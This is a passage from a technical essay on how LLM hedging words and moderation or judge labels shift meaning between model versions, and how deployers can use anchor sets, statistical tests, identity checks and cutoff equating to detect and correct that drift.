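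So a new version that has learned more facts may interpret "possible" differently in the same sentence, even if nothing about the word has changed. This matters when a model reports someone else's uncertainty. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two research findings that scientists called "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. These headlines don't convey the same uncertainty as the original text, though most readers will prefer them to more literal ones.

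Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked about the words alone, without the statements. They gave 19 models from six companies 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". In one condition the model replied with a single number from 0 to 100, and in another it also explained its choice. They ran each prompt ten times.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and almost exactly matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 in the models and 37 in the human benchmark from Mosteller and Youtz. Using Duan and colleagues' human average of 46 instead would remove most of that difference.

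Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the other words, both negative ones like "unlikely" and positive ones like "likely". Petridis and colleagues infer that people will underestimate the risk when a model describes side effects as "unlikely", because the word stands for a higher probability in the model's answer than the reader assumes. That follows only if a model uses the word for the same probability it gives when asked for a number, and the experiment didn't test this.

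Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers steadier from run to run but increased the differences between models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, however, became much less steady on "possible", perhaps because the explanations brought out different readings of an ambiguous word. The small model GPT-5.4-nano once gave an explanation for why "impossible" meant a 90% chance. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% after estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt it had received.

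### Five releases of GPT-5

Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test, which provides the best comparison of successive versions in one product line. They gave a model a number, such as 70, and asked for a word that describes that probability. In a separate query, they asked what number the word stands for. If the model turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error is 5 points. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25.

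| Release | Average round-trip error | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.63 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.19 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.15 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.02 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | 15 |

The averages show no trend across releases, and the differences between them are probably noise. Petridis and colleagues tested whether each model did better than chance, but not whether the releases differed from each other. Each average comes from 150 trials, but these used only 26 different starting numbers, and repeated trials with the same number aren't independent. If the errors vary by about as much as their average size (a guess, but a reasonable one for this kind of data), even the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

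This test can't detect whether the words changed meaning, even with a larger sample. Suppose one version uses "likely" for 70% and reads it as 70%, and the next uses it for 80% and reads it as 80%. Both have an error of zero, although the word's meaning has shifted by ten points. The table does suggest that all five releases are about equally consistent with themselves. Size seems to matter more than release date, since GPT-5.4-nano had an average error of 26.77, slightly worse than always answering 50.

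### How sure a model is when it hedges

Researchers can measure how sure a model is of an answer by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the first. If two out of ten do, the model's confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used a given word, for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

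Whether a model hedged at all revealed more about its confidence than which hedging word it chose. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedging words by confidence, counting the absence of a hedge as a word, and compared the rankings between question sets. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A deployer who treats "probably" and "possibly" differently may therefore be relying on a distinction that the model doesn't make consistently.

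One pair in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, is close to a version comparison. In the newer model, the confidence behind a given word typically varied less across question sets, by 11% of the average instead of 33%. But the differences between words also shrank, from 22% of the average to 8%. If the average confidence were 0.8 in both versions, words that were about 0.18 from the average in the older version would be about 0.06 from it in the newer one.

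This looks like the loss of resolution that Zhang and Yang found in one of their judges, though much milder. The newer model's words are more predictable but help the reader less in deciding which answers to doubt. This is only one pair of models, and Liu and Cohan didn't test whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash in the prompt that it has good access to its own uncertainty had a similar effect, reducing the differences between its words from 22% to 15%.

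Confidence in this sense measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times in a row counts as fully confident. A model's wording can also fail to match its confidence. In an example from Duan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered five times out of five that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze. When prompted to express uncertainty, it gave the same answer but said it was "not completely confident". On a medical exam question where its repeated answers disagreed, it said it was "fairly confident" and was wrong.

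### How often the hedged answers are right

Liu and colleagues measured how often seven models' answers were correct when they used each word, across seven question sets. Accuracy measured on part of a set predicted accuracy on the rest with an average error of 8 percentage points. The error rose to 18 points on a different set, and it was 17 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage. A deployer can therefore get much better estimates by measuring the words on its own kind of question than by asking the model for a percentage, but word accuracies taken from a different question set are no improvement.

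The accuracy of answers labeled with a word such as "uncertain" varies with the difficulty of the questions, and the correlation between the two averaged 0.76. If "uncertain" answers were 60% correct last year and are 80% correct this year, customers may just be asking easier questions.

A model's hedging also depends on the situation in the prompt. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. How much the models hedged, and how well their hedging matched whether their answers were correct, varied drastically between roles.

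Duan and colleagues tested whether the values people assign to these words can predict which of a model's answers are right. They compiled a table of 115 expressions, each with an average of 336 human ratings, and had models answer questions while expressing uncertainty in words. For GPT-4o on grade-school maths problems, the human values predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41. They then fitted a new value for each word, chosen so that correct answers would tend to have higher values than wrong ones. This raised the AUC to about 0.6.

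Some of the fitted values are very far from the human ones. These come from a set of science questions:

| Expression | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 | not listed |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 | not listed |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The 0.36 for "very likely" is the value people give to "uncertain", which is where the paper's title comes from. These values are fitted weights rather than measured accuracies, so they don't show that GPT-4o is right only 36% of the time when it writes "very likely", or never right when it writes "likely". Many of them probably depend on very few answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, "highly probable" got a value of 1.00 and "highly likely" got 0.01, which can't reflect a real difference in meaning. The prompt also gave the models a list of expressions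 to use, so their choices may differ from what they would write without one.

For the same reasons, the drop in "almost certain" from 0.88 in GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.68 in GPT-4o is weak evidence of drift between two models from one vendor. A more reliable result is that values fitted to one model's answers still helped predict which of another model's answers were correct, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.72. Models therefore seem to hedge in fairly similar ways, and a deployer's old list of word values would probably still be of some use with a new model, even if some entries were wrong.

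### What training does to hedging

A developer can choose which word a model uses for each level of confidence. In the 2025 study *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, researchers fine-tuned a model on answers with added hedges, taken from a table that assigns an expression to each confidence level. They then swapped in a different table, with "doubtful", "uncertain" and "maybe" at three neighbouring levels in the lower half. The model learned it just as well, scoring 0.80 for how faithfully its words matched its confidence, compared with 0.78 for the original table.

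The researchers adjusted the scoring to fit the new words. A vendor that did the same between two versions could report equally good results for both, even though customers who had learned what "uncertain" meant in the old version would misread it in the new one.

Most training affects hedging less deliberately. In preference training, a developer collects people's judgments about which of two answers is better and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, often using a reward model that predicts those judgments. Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that reward models score plain statements higher than hedged ones, which pushes a model towards dropping its hedges. They also found that expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt in three of the four datasets they examined for instruction training, an earlier stage.

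The effect on accuracy depends on which hedges disappear. If training removes "uncertain" from a random half of the 200 answers that the old version labeled this way in the example above, the remaining 100 are still 60% correct, so $a_v$ doesn't change. But the plain answers now include 40 more errors, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If the model instead stops hedging mainly where it is right, the accuracy of "uncertain" answers falls.

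One study in Ulmer and colleagues' review found that preference training improved the calibration of the percentages models state, though it worsened the calibration of the probabilities they compute internally. Hedges also still carried some information in the chat models of a few years ago. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 25%. Answers worded as certain were right only 53% of the time, but that was still well above the 32% for hedged answers.

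More recent work suggests that changes to preference training can affect how many errors a model makes confidently without changing its accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a modified training method that reduced confident errors from 1,718 to 1,627, while accuracy stayed at about 48%. The reduction is small, and the study measured confidence rather than wording.

No published study seems to have tracked the accuracy of one uncertainty word across successive releases of the same model. The nearest evidence on whether newer models handle uncertainty better in general comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which scored older and newer models from four families on a behavioural measure of epistemic honesty. All four newer models scored higher, by 0.052 on average. The p-value was 0.125, the lowest possible with only four pairs, so the result is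 encouraging but can't establish a general trend. The measure also doesn't depend on hedge words, so a newer model could score higher whether its "uncertain" answers had become more accurate, less accurate or just more common.

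## Detecting that a label has changed meaning

The easiest thing for a deployer to watch is the share of live traffic that gets each label, but that share depends on the traffic as well as on the model. With $\pi$, $m$ and $f$ again standing for the harmful share of messages, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of messages labeled "high risk" is

$$r = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

The deployer sees only $r$, which depends on three unknown numbers. In the constructed example, version A labels 17% of messages "high risk" when 10% are harmful. If that 17% falls to 12%, version A may still be running, with harmful messages down from 10% of traffic to 3%. Or the vendor may have switched to version B, which has twice the miss rate, just as harmful messages rose to 17% of traffic. In that case, the switch would hide the increase in abuse.

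People could check whether a label has changed meaning by labeling a fresh sample of traffic, but if only 3% of messages are harmful, they would have to read more than 3,000 to find 100 harmful ones. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of cases, takes less work because people label it only once. Since the cases stay the same, any change in the model's labels must come from the model, its prompt or settings, or the randomness in its output.

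### Choosing the anchors

Many of the anchors should lie near the cutoff, where a small shift in score changes the label. A set of only clear cases, such as death threats and cake recipes, would show no change. The old version's scores show which cases are close to the cutoff. If the model returns only labels, the deployer can run each case several times and pick those whose label varies.

The set also needs clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, to check whether the model still distinguishes the two at all. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors at random from their research proposals, 62% of the sets lacked clean or flawed examples and so couldn't be used for this check.

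Each category and language in use needs its own anchors, since a model can become stricter in one and not in another. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the models' strictness relative to human graders differed by up to 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. The two sets also differed in genre and grading rules, so language may not be the cause, but the result is a good reason not to test only in English.

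Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a Python process, also belong in the set. Shire and Kim found that an update can increase false alarms on these prompts far more than on ordinary harmless ones.

A deployer can count the labels that changed between versions without knowing which ones are right, but needs human labels to tell whether the new version is better. Those human labels can go out of date. If a harmless word turns into a slur and the vendor retrains the model to catch it, the model's correct new labels will look like errors when compared with the old human labels.

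The anchors should also stay out of training data. Public test sets are convenient, but a vendor may have trained on them, and the new version could then do better on the anchors than on live traffic. Private examples are safer, as long as the vendor doesn't train on what customers send it.

Before any upgrade, it's best to score the anchors several times with the current version and save the results, prompt and settings, because the old version may not be available afterwards. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four models in September 2025, and only one was still available in the same way a year later.

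### Counting the labels that changed

Suppose a deployer scores 200 anchors with the old and new versions. Under the new version, 18 anchors lose the label "high risk" and 4 gain it. So 22 labels changed (11%), and there are 14 fewer "high risk" anchors, which lowers their share by 7 percentage points.

An exact paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the 22 anchors that changed. If the two versions were equally strict, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

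$$\frac{1+22+231+1540+7315}{2^{22}} \approx 0.0022$$

Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.004. The new version is almost certainly more lenient on cases like these. The set contains far more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, so we can't conclude that 11% of live messages will change label.

This test detects only a change in strictness. If 11 anchors had lost the label and 11 had gained it, the p-value would be 1, although 22 labels would have changed. To find out whether the new version has reordered the cases, the deployer has to compare that count with how many labels change when the old version scores the anchors twice. If a rerun changes 5 labels, 22 is a lot, but if it changes 20, the upgrade may have had no effect.

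Random variation can account for much of the change in a model's top-ranked items after an upgrade. When Zhang and Yang ran GPT-5.5 twice on 220 research proposals, 18% of the proposals in its top 30% changed between runs. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed 27%, so about two thirds of that change would probably have occurred without an upgrade.

Small anchor sets give weak evidence. With 50 anchors and similar proportions, 5 might lose the label and 1 gain it, which gives a p-value of 0.22. If only five labels in a category change, the result can't reach the usual 5% significance level, even if all five change in the same direction.

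### How many anchors a score test needs

Scores can reveal a shift that is too small to change many labels. The deployer subtracts each anchor's old score from its new one and tests whether the average difference is zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, the deployer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

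anchors, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the deployer wants to detect a shift of 0.02, the formula gives 196 anchors. Detecting a shift of 0.01 would take four times as many.

Sunkavalli tried this kind of monitor on the five upgrades in the essay study, using the average of three runs as each essay's grade. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and it raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests where the version hadn't changed. The remaining shift, a drop of 19 points out of 1,000 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays to detect.

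Testing with those 100 essays detected the Opus shift 99% of the time, so fewer would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the upgrades. For a 19-point shift, the formula gives 48 essays at a standard deviation of 47 and 235 at 104, so the standard deviation for the Opus upgrade was probably near the lower end. For the 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the formula gives only five essays even at 104, though it somewhat underestimates the number needed when sets are that small.

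Monitoring agreement with human graders was less efficient. With 20 essays, a test based on weighted kappa detected the large Sonnet shift 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the grades had risen or fallen. But an average difference can also miss changes, because opposite changes on weak and strong cases can cancel out, as they partly did for Gemma.

### Monitoring without a known upgrade

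These tests work well for a single comparison before and after a known upgrade. A deployer worried about silent changes has to keep testing, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a z-test on a rolling window of recent results and repeated it after every new result, a method Li describes as the industry default. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

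Li developed an alternative for companies that use a language model as a judge to rate their product's answers. If the ratings fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. A deployer of a moderation model faces the same problem with incoming messages.

The company sets aside 200 anchors with human ratings and records the average gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones. During monitoring, the current judge rates one randomly chosen anchor for every five live items. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so the average gap should stay the same unless the judge changes.

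Li tracks the gap with a series of imaginary bets. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each anchor, bets that the gap will be lower than it was at the start. After anchor $n$, the bettor's wealth is

$$W_n = W_{n-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_n(g_0-g_n)\bigr)$$

Here $g_n$ is the gap for that anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $g_0$ is the average gap at the start. The bet size $\lambda_n$ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. This limit covers the whole run, so the company can check the result after every anchor without raising the false-alarm rate.

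For a judge that rates five qualities, Li uses ten bettors, one for each quality and direction of change, and raises an alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. If the judge becomes stricter and the rescaled gap falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the wealth of the bettor for that change grows by 5% per anchor with $\lambda = 1$. If every anchor showed a gap of 0.45, the wealth would pass 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 live items.

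Other bettors watch for a fall in the live ratings. A stricter judge lowers those ratings too, so it may set off both the anchor alarm and the live alarm. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm or within a set number of items after it. If the anchor alarm hasn't gone off by then, the rule attributes the change to the product.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. One dataset contained chatbot answers and the other contained summaries.

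| What changed | Result counted | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge replaced by another version | Attributed to the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge given a stricter prompt | Attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product got worse | Attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | False alarm, Li's method | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Nothing | False alarm, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

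Changing the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash made it slightly more lenient. The method typically took about 500 live items to detect the change. This was an easy test of attribution, because the live alarm responds only to falling ratings and a more lenient judge raises ratings.

The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live ratings too. The rule was right in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct answer in those runs, reasoning that nobody can trust the live ratings until someone has recalibrated the judge. A company that gets this verdict therefore still has to check whether its product has got worse.

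The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rating for every 20 items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, the same sparse setup wrongly attributed 98 of 120 changes to the product, because the live alarm went off long before the anchors had supplied enough evidence.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Li's method shows that a judge has changed but not whether its scale shifted, its rankings changed or it stopped telling cases apart. Zhang and Yang propose an audit for this purpose that takes about 200 calls to the models. It asks three questions in a fixed order:

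| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Resolution: does the new version still tell cases apart? | More than half of the ratings have the same value, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart |
| Order: does it rank the cases differently? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a rerun |
| Origin: has the whole scale shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions |

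Resolution comes first because averages and rankings mean little if nearly every case gets the same rating. Order comes before origin because moving the cutoff can't undo a change in ranking.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing results from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral upgrades, so the audit's success on those three is weak evidence that it works. They then froze the thresholds and applied them to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, using 288 calls for each pair. Both new models still separated clean from flawed anchors well. The GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions and the DeepSeek models on 16.7%, so the audit diagnosed a shift in origin both times. The researchers checked the GPT result by rating 220 more proposals and found the shift there too, but they did not do this check for DeepSeek.

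However, they applied only the thresholds for resolution and origin to these pairs. On the GPT anchors, the rankings from the two versions agreed at 0.85, while reruns of the same version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. Under a literal reading of the audit's second question, this would have counted as a change in order. The difference is small and the rule has no margin for chance, so a deployer would need to add one.

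For Qwen and Gemma, 24 anchors with a fixed mix of clean and flawed cases gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. Results close to a threshold were less stable. The GPT pair's 12.5% was near the 10% limit, and smaller sets matched the full set's diagnosis only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend rating a larger sample in such cases.

### What anchors miss

Anchors are better for detecting a shift than for measuring its size in live traffic. They overstated the change in Gemma's strictness but understated the change in GPT's, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 in the wider pool. The GPT versions also disagreed on 33% of decisions in the pool, far more than on the anchors.

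Changes in rare categories are harder to detect. If a deployer spreads 200 anchors evenly over ten categories and five languages, each combination gets four. Even if all four changed label in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.125. Testing all 50 combinations separately would also produce false alarms by chance. Li's method combines all topics for a similar reason, which makes it less sensitive to a judge that has changed on only one of them. An anchor set also lacks any slang invented after it was built.

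It would help to know in advance which cases an update is likely to affect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals for predicting which questions a model would get wrong after its predecessor had got them right. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how far the output probabilities had moved helped more often on harder maths and code. No signal was best for every update. The study covered right and wrong answers, not safety labels, but its result is a reason to rescore a broad set of cases instead of only those that look risky.

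Leaked anchors are difficult to detect. Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of essays and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of memorisation, but Sunkavalli calls the test weak because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. Asking a model whether it recognises a text doesn't work well either. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 3 often answered that it recognised a proposal but couldn't give its title. A practical safeguard is to add some new private anchors at each upgrade and check whether they show the same shift as the old ones.

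### Checking which model is answering

A deployer who uses a hosted model may not know when to rescore the anchors, because the model behind a name can change. A small set of test inputs can give some warning. Sunkavalli had every model grade the same 12 essays three times during the study, at the lowest randomness setting. In a later round, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had withdrawn it. Those failures were easy to spot, but the study offers no evidence on how well 12 essays would reveal a silent change.

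The same model may give different answers for harmless reasons, so comparing only a few can mislead. Statistical tests compare many answers instead. One of them, model equality testing, checks whether texts from a hosted service could plausibly come from the same distribution as texts from a trusted copy of the model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

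Cheaper tests use very short answers. When asked for a random number, a model gives some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such differences to identify a model from answers of a single token, which is a word or part of one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) likewise repeats simple questions that have a fixed set of possible answers and compares how often each answer appears.

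The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), 11 of 24 such services failed a test of whether they were running the model they advertised. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a vendor can also change how it runs a model and still regard it as the same one. Asking the vendor may therefore not reveal the change.

These tests vary in sensitivity. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a monitor tested a self-hosted model every hour while the researchers made five kinds of change to it. The monitor caught every change at the next test except a small reduction in temperature (the setting that controls randomness), which took 18 tests. Other methods ignore small changes on purpose, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), because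 they aim to tell one known model from another.

Identity tests don't show whether or how a label has changed. A model may fail one after a temperature change that leaves nearly all labels the same, and it could pass one after a little fine-tuning that moves a cutoff. A failed test is a good reason to rescore the anchors, but the next scheduled check is still worth running after a pass.

### When a past audit should expire

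An audit of a model's error rates describes the version the auditors tested, but New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini argues that an audit should expire when the model changes, regardless of the audit's age.

Facchini had models decide how much to invest in a startup, while varying the founder's name and university. He or she tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same dated model name and identical prompts. The overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names disappeared. A rerun five weeks later showed much smaller changes in most of the effects. However, no single effect passed the strictest statistical test, and the cause is unclear because the 2025 records don't show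 which model answered.

Vendors' announcements are not a reliable warning. OpenAI and Mistral each promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but Facchini found that both gave three months' notice for models in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

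Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and repeating the audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a failed identity test. The main objection is that repeating audits is expensive, since some vendors release new versions every few months. Old audits also keep some value. All 16 of Facchini's test runs, across five vendors, favoured founders from elite universities, so the first audit's finding about the direction of the bias still held for later models.

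For safety labels, the size of an error rate usually matters more than its direction. One of the Mistral-7B updates in Shire and Kim's study halved the share of harmful prompts that a classifier caught, so an audit done before that update would have been badly wrong afterward. A reasonable compromise is to rescore the anchors after every known change and repeat the full audit only if the labels or scores have changed.

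Some changes are unannounced, so audits also need an expiry date. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in September and October 2026, but its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over those five weeks. A deployer who relied only on the name would have had no reason to check for a change. Facchini can't rule out that ordinary variation between runs caused the rise.

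## Recalibrating the rules that act on labels

When the anchors show that a new version labels cases differently, the deployer can often compensate by moving the cutoff. But no cutoff makes the new version match the old one in every respect, so the deployer first has to choose what to keep the same.

### What to hold constant

In the constructed example, version A caught 80 of 100 harmful messages and flagged 90 of 900 harmless ones, while version B caught 60 and flagged 18. Suppose B labels a message "high risk" if it scores at least 0.50, and the deployer can see the scores and change the cutoff. The last column of the table counts 1 penalty point for each harmless message flagged and 10 for each harmful one missed, which gives version A a total of 290.

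| Aim | Cutoff for B | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | All flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cutoff | 0.50 | 60 | 18 | 78 | 418 |
| Keep A's miss rate (20%) | 0.30 | 80 | 50 | 130 | 250 |
| Keep A's share flagged (17%) | 0.20 | 88 | 82 | 170 | 202 |
| Keep A's false-alarm rate (10%) | 0.18 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 190 |
| Reach the lowest cost | 0.09 | 96 | 135 | 231 | 175 |

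If B separated harmful from harmless messages exactly as well as A, then matching A's miss rate, false-alarm rate or share of flags would give the same cutoff. The cutoffs differ because B separates them better. Keeping A's miss rate therefore results in fewer false alarms, while keeping its false-alarm rate results in fewer misses.

Keeping the share of flagged messages the same makes sense when people review every flag and can read only so many a day, and it needs no human labels. But both versions have to score the same messages. If a deployer set B's cutoff so that this month's share of flags matched last month's, a real rise in abuse would raise the cutoff, and much of the extra abuse would go unflagged.

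A fixed share can also hide a change in who gets flagged. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied a hospital alert list of fixed length. After an update that added new data, patients without lab results fell behind patients who had them. The researchers then gave patients without lab results the same share of the list as they had under a model retrained without the new data. The list then caught 18.7% of them, against 18.8% for the retrained model, and caught almost as many patients overall as before the correction. But the catch rate for Black patients, which rose from 3.9% to 11.7%, was still below the retrained model's 14.2%. A deployer whose new moderation model has become more lenient in only one language could likewise set a separate cutoff for that language.

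Keeping the miss rate the same is easiest to defend when a missed case does serious damage, as with suicide threats, or when the deployer has promised a regulator or customer a certain catch rate. But it is hard to find enough harmful cases with human labels to measure the miss rate precisely. With 100 such cases, a measured miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because harmless messages are plentiful. It also doesn't depend on how common harmful messages are, so it suits deployers whose traffic is unpredictable. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends it for security software, where attacks change quickly and ordinary traffic doesn't. To hold a false-alarm rate $p$ to within a fraction $r$ of its target, a deployer needs about

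$$n = \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

harmless messages. For a target of 10%, give or take a quarter, that is 640 messages. For a target of 0.1% it is 64,000. At such low rates the sample also has to be very clean. If one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless messages is really harmful, those messages could use up the whole allowance, and the cutoff would end up too high.

The last option is to minimise expected cost. Hu writes the cost per message as

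$$R(c) = (1-\pi)\,f(c) + \pi\lambda\,m(c)$$

where $\pi$ is the harmful share, $f(c)$ and $m(c)$ are the false-alarm and miss rates at cutoff $c$, and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the scores are calibrated, the best cutoff follows directly. Flagging a message that has probability $p$ of being harmful costs $1-p$ on average, and letting it through costs $\lambda p$, so flagging is cheaper when $p$ is above $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, that is 0.09.

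A deployer who sets a cutoff is implicitly deciding how many wrongly blocked jokes are as bad as one missed death threat, even though the number is hard to choose and many deployers would rather not choose it. For example, if the scores are calibrated, a deployer who blocks only above 0.5 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

### Translating an old cutoff into a new one

A deployer who wants to keep the old labels as far as possible can have both versions of the model score the same cases, which requires no human labels. The methods come from educational testing, where examiners use equating to compare marks from different versions of an exam.

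A mean offset moves the cutoff by the difference between the average scores:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Linear equating also allows for a change in the spread of the scores, which $\sigma$ measures as a standard deviation:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(c_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

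Suppose the old scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the new ones average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the old cutoff was 0.70. The mean offset gives a new cutoff of 0.60, and linear equating gives 0.45. Linear equating keeps the cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the average, as it was on the old scale. The mean offset puts it three standard deviations above the new average, so it would flag far fewer cases than before.

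Equipercentile equating makes no assumption about the shape of the change. It picks the new cutoff that leaves the same share of cases below it:

$$F_{\text{new}}(c_{\text{new}}) = F_{\text{old}}(c_{\text{old}})$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of cases that score below $c$.

For example, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored 99,343 sentences with Perspective. Under the old scores, a quarter of the sentences, or about 24,836, fell in each quarter of the scale. Under the new scores, 48,600 fell below 0.25, 25,796 between 0.25 and 0.5, 19,719 between 0.5 and 0.75, and 5,228 above 0.75.

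An old cutoff of 0.75 flagged the top quarter of sentences. Under the new scores, 24,947 sentences, almost exactly a quarter, score 0.5 or more, so the matching cutoff is about 0.50. An old cutoff of 0.5 flagged half the sentences, or about 49,672. Flagging that many under the new scores means adding 24,725 of the 25,796 sentences that score between 0.25 and 0.5. That is 96% of them, so if scores are spread evenly within that range, the matching cutoff is about 0.26.

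The same calculation turns an old cutoff of 0.25 into about 0.13, though this is a rougher estimate because nearly half the sentences are in the lowest range and probably aren't spread evenly within it. The three cutoffs fall by 0.25, 0.24 and 0.12, so no single mean offset would have been right for all of them.

A researcher who lowered the toxicity cutoff from 0.5 to 0.26 would label about as many sentences toxic as in 2020, but not exactly the same ones, because the two versions don't rank the sentences identically. Matching the old version this way keeps a system stable, but it also keeps the old version's mistakes. Here, it would bring back many of the false alarms that Google may have removed by retraining.

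Vendors can equate scores on their customers' behalf. *MUSE: Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026), which is unrelated to the chatbot-testing platform of the same name, describes how the fraud detection company Feedzai does this for several dozen clients. Feedzai converts each new model's scores so that their distribution stays stable and clients can keep their cutoffs. It can do this without labeled data and without knowing the cutoffs.

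Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes something similar but uses only harmless cases. After every retraining, the vendor converts the scores so that one harmless case in 1,000 always scores 0.5 or higher, and one in 10,000 scores 0.7 or higher. In a test on new credit card transactions, Berlin found that for target false-alarm rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the actual rate differed from the target by at most 2.3% of the target. The test used a single fraud detector and didn't retrain it, so it doesn't show how well the conversion holds up over a series of real updates.

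### Correcting against human labels

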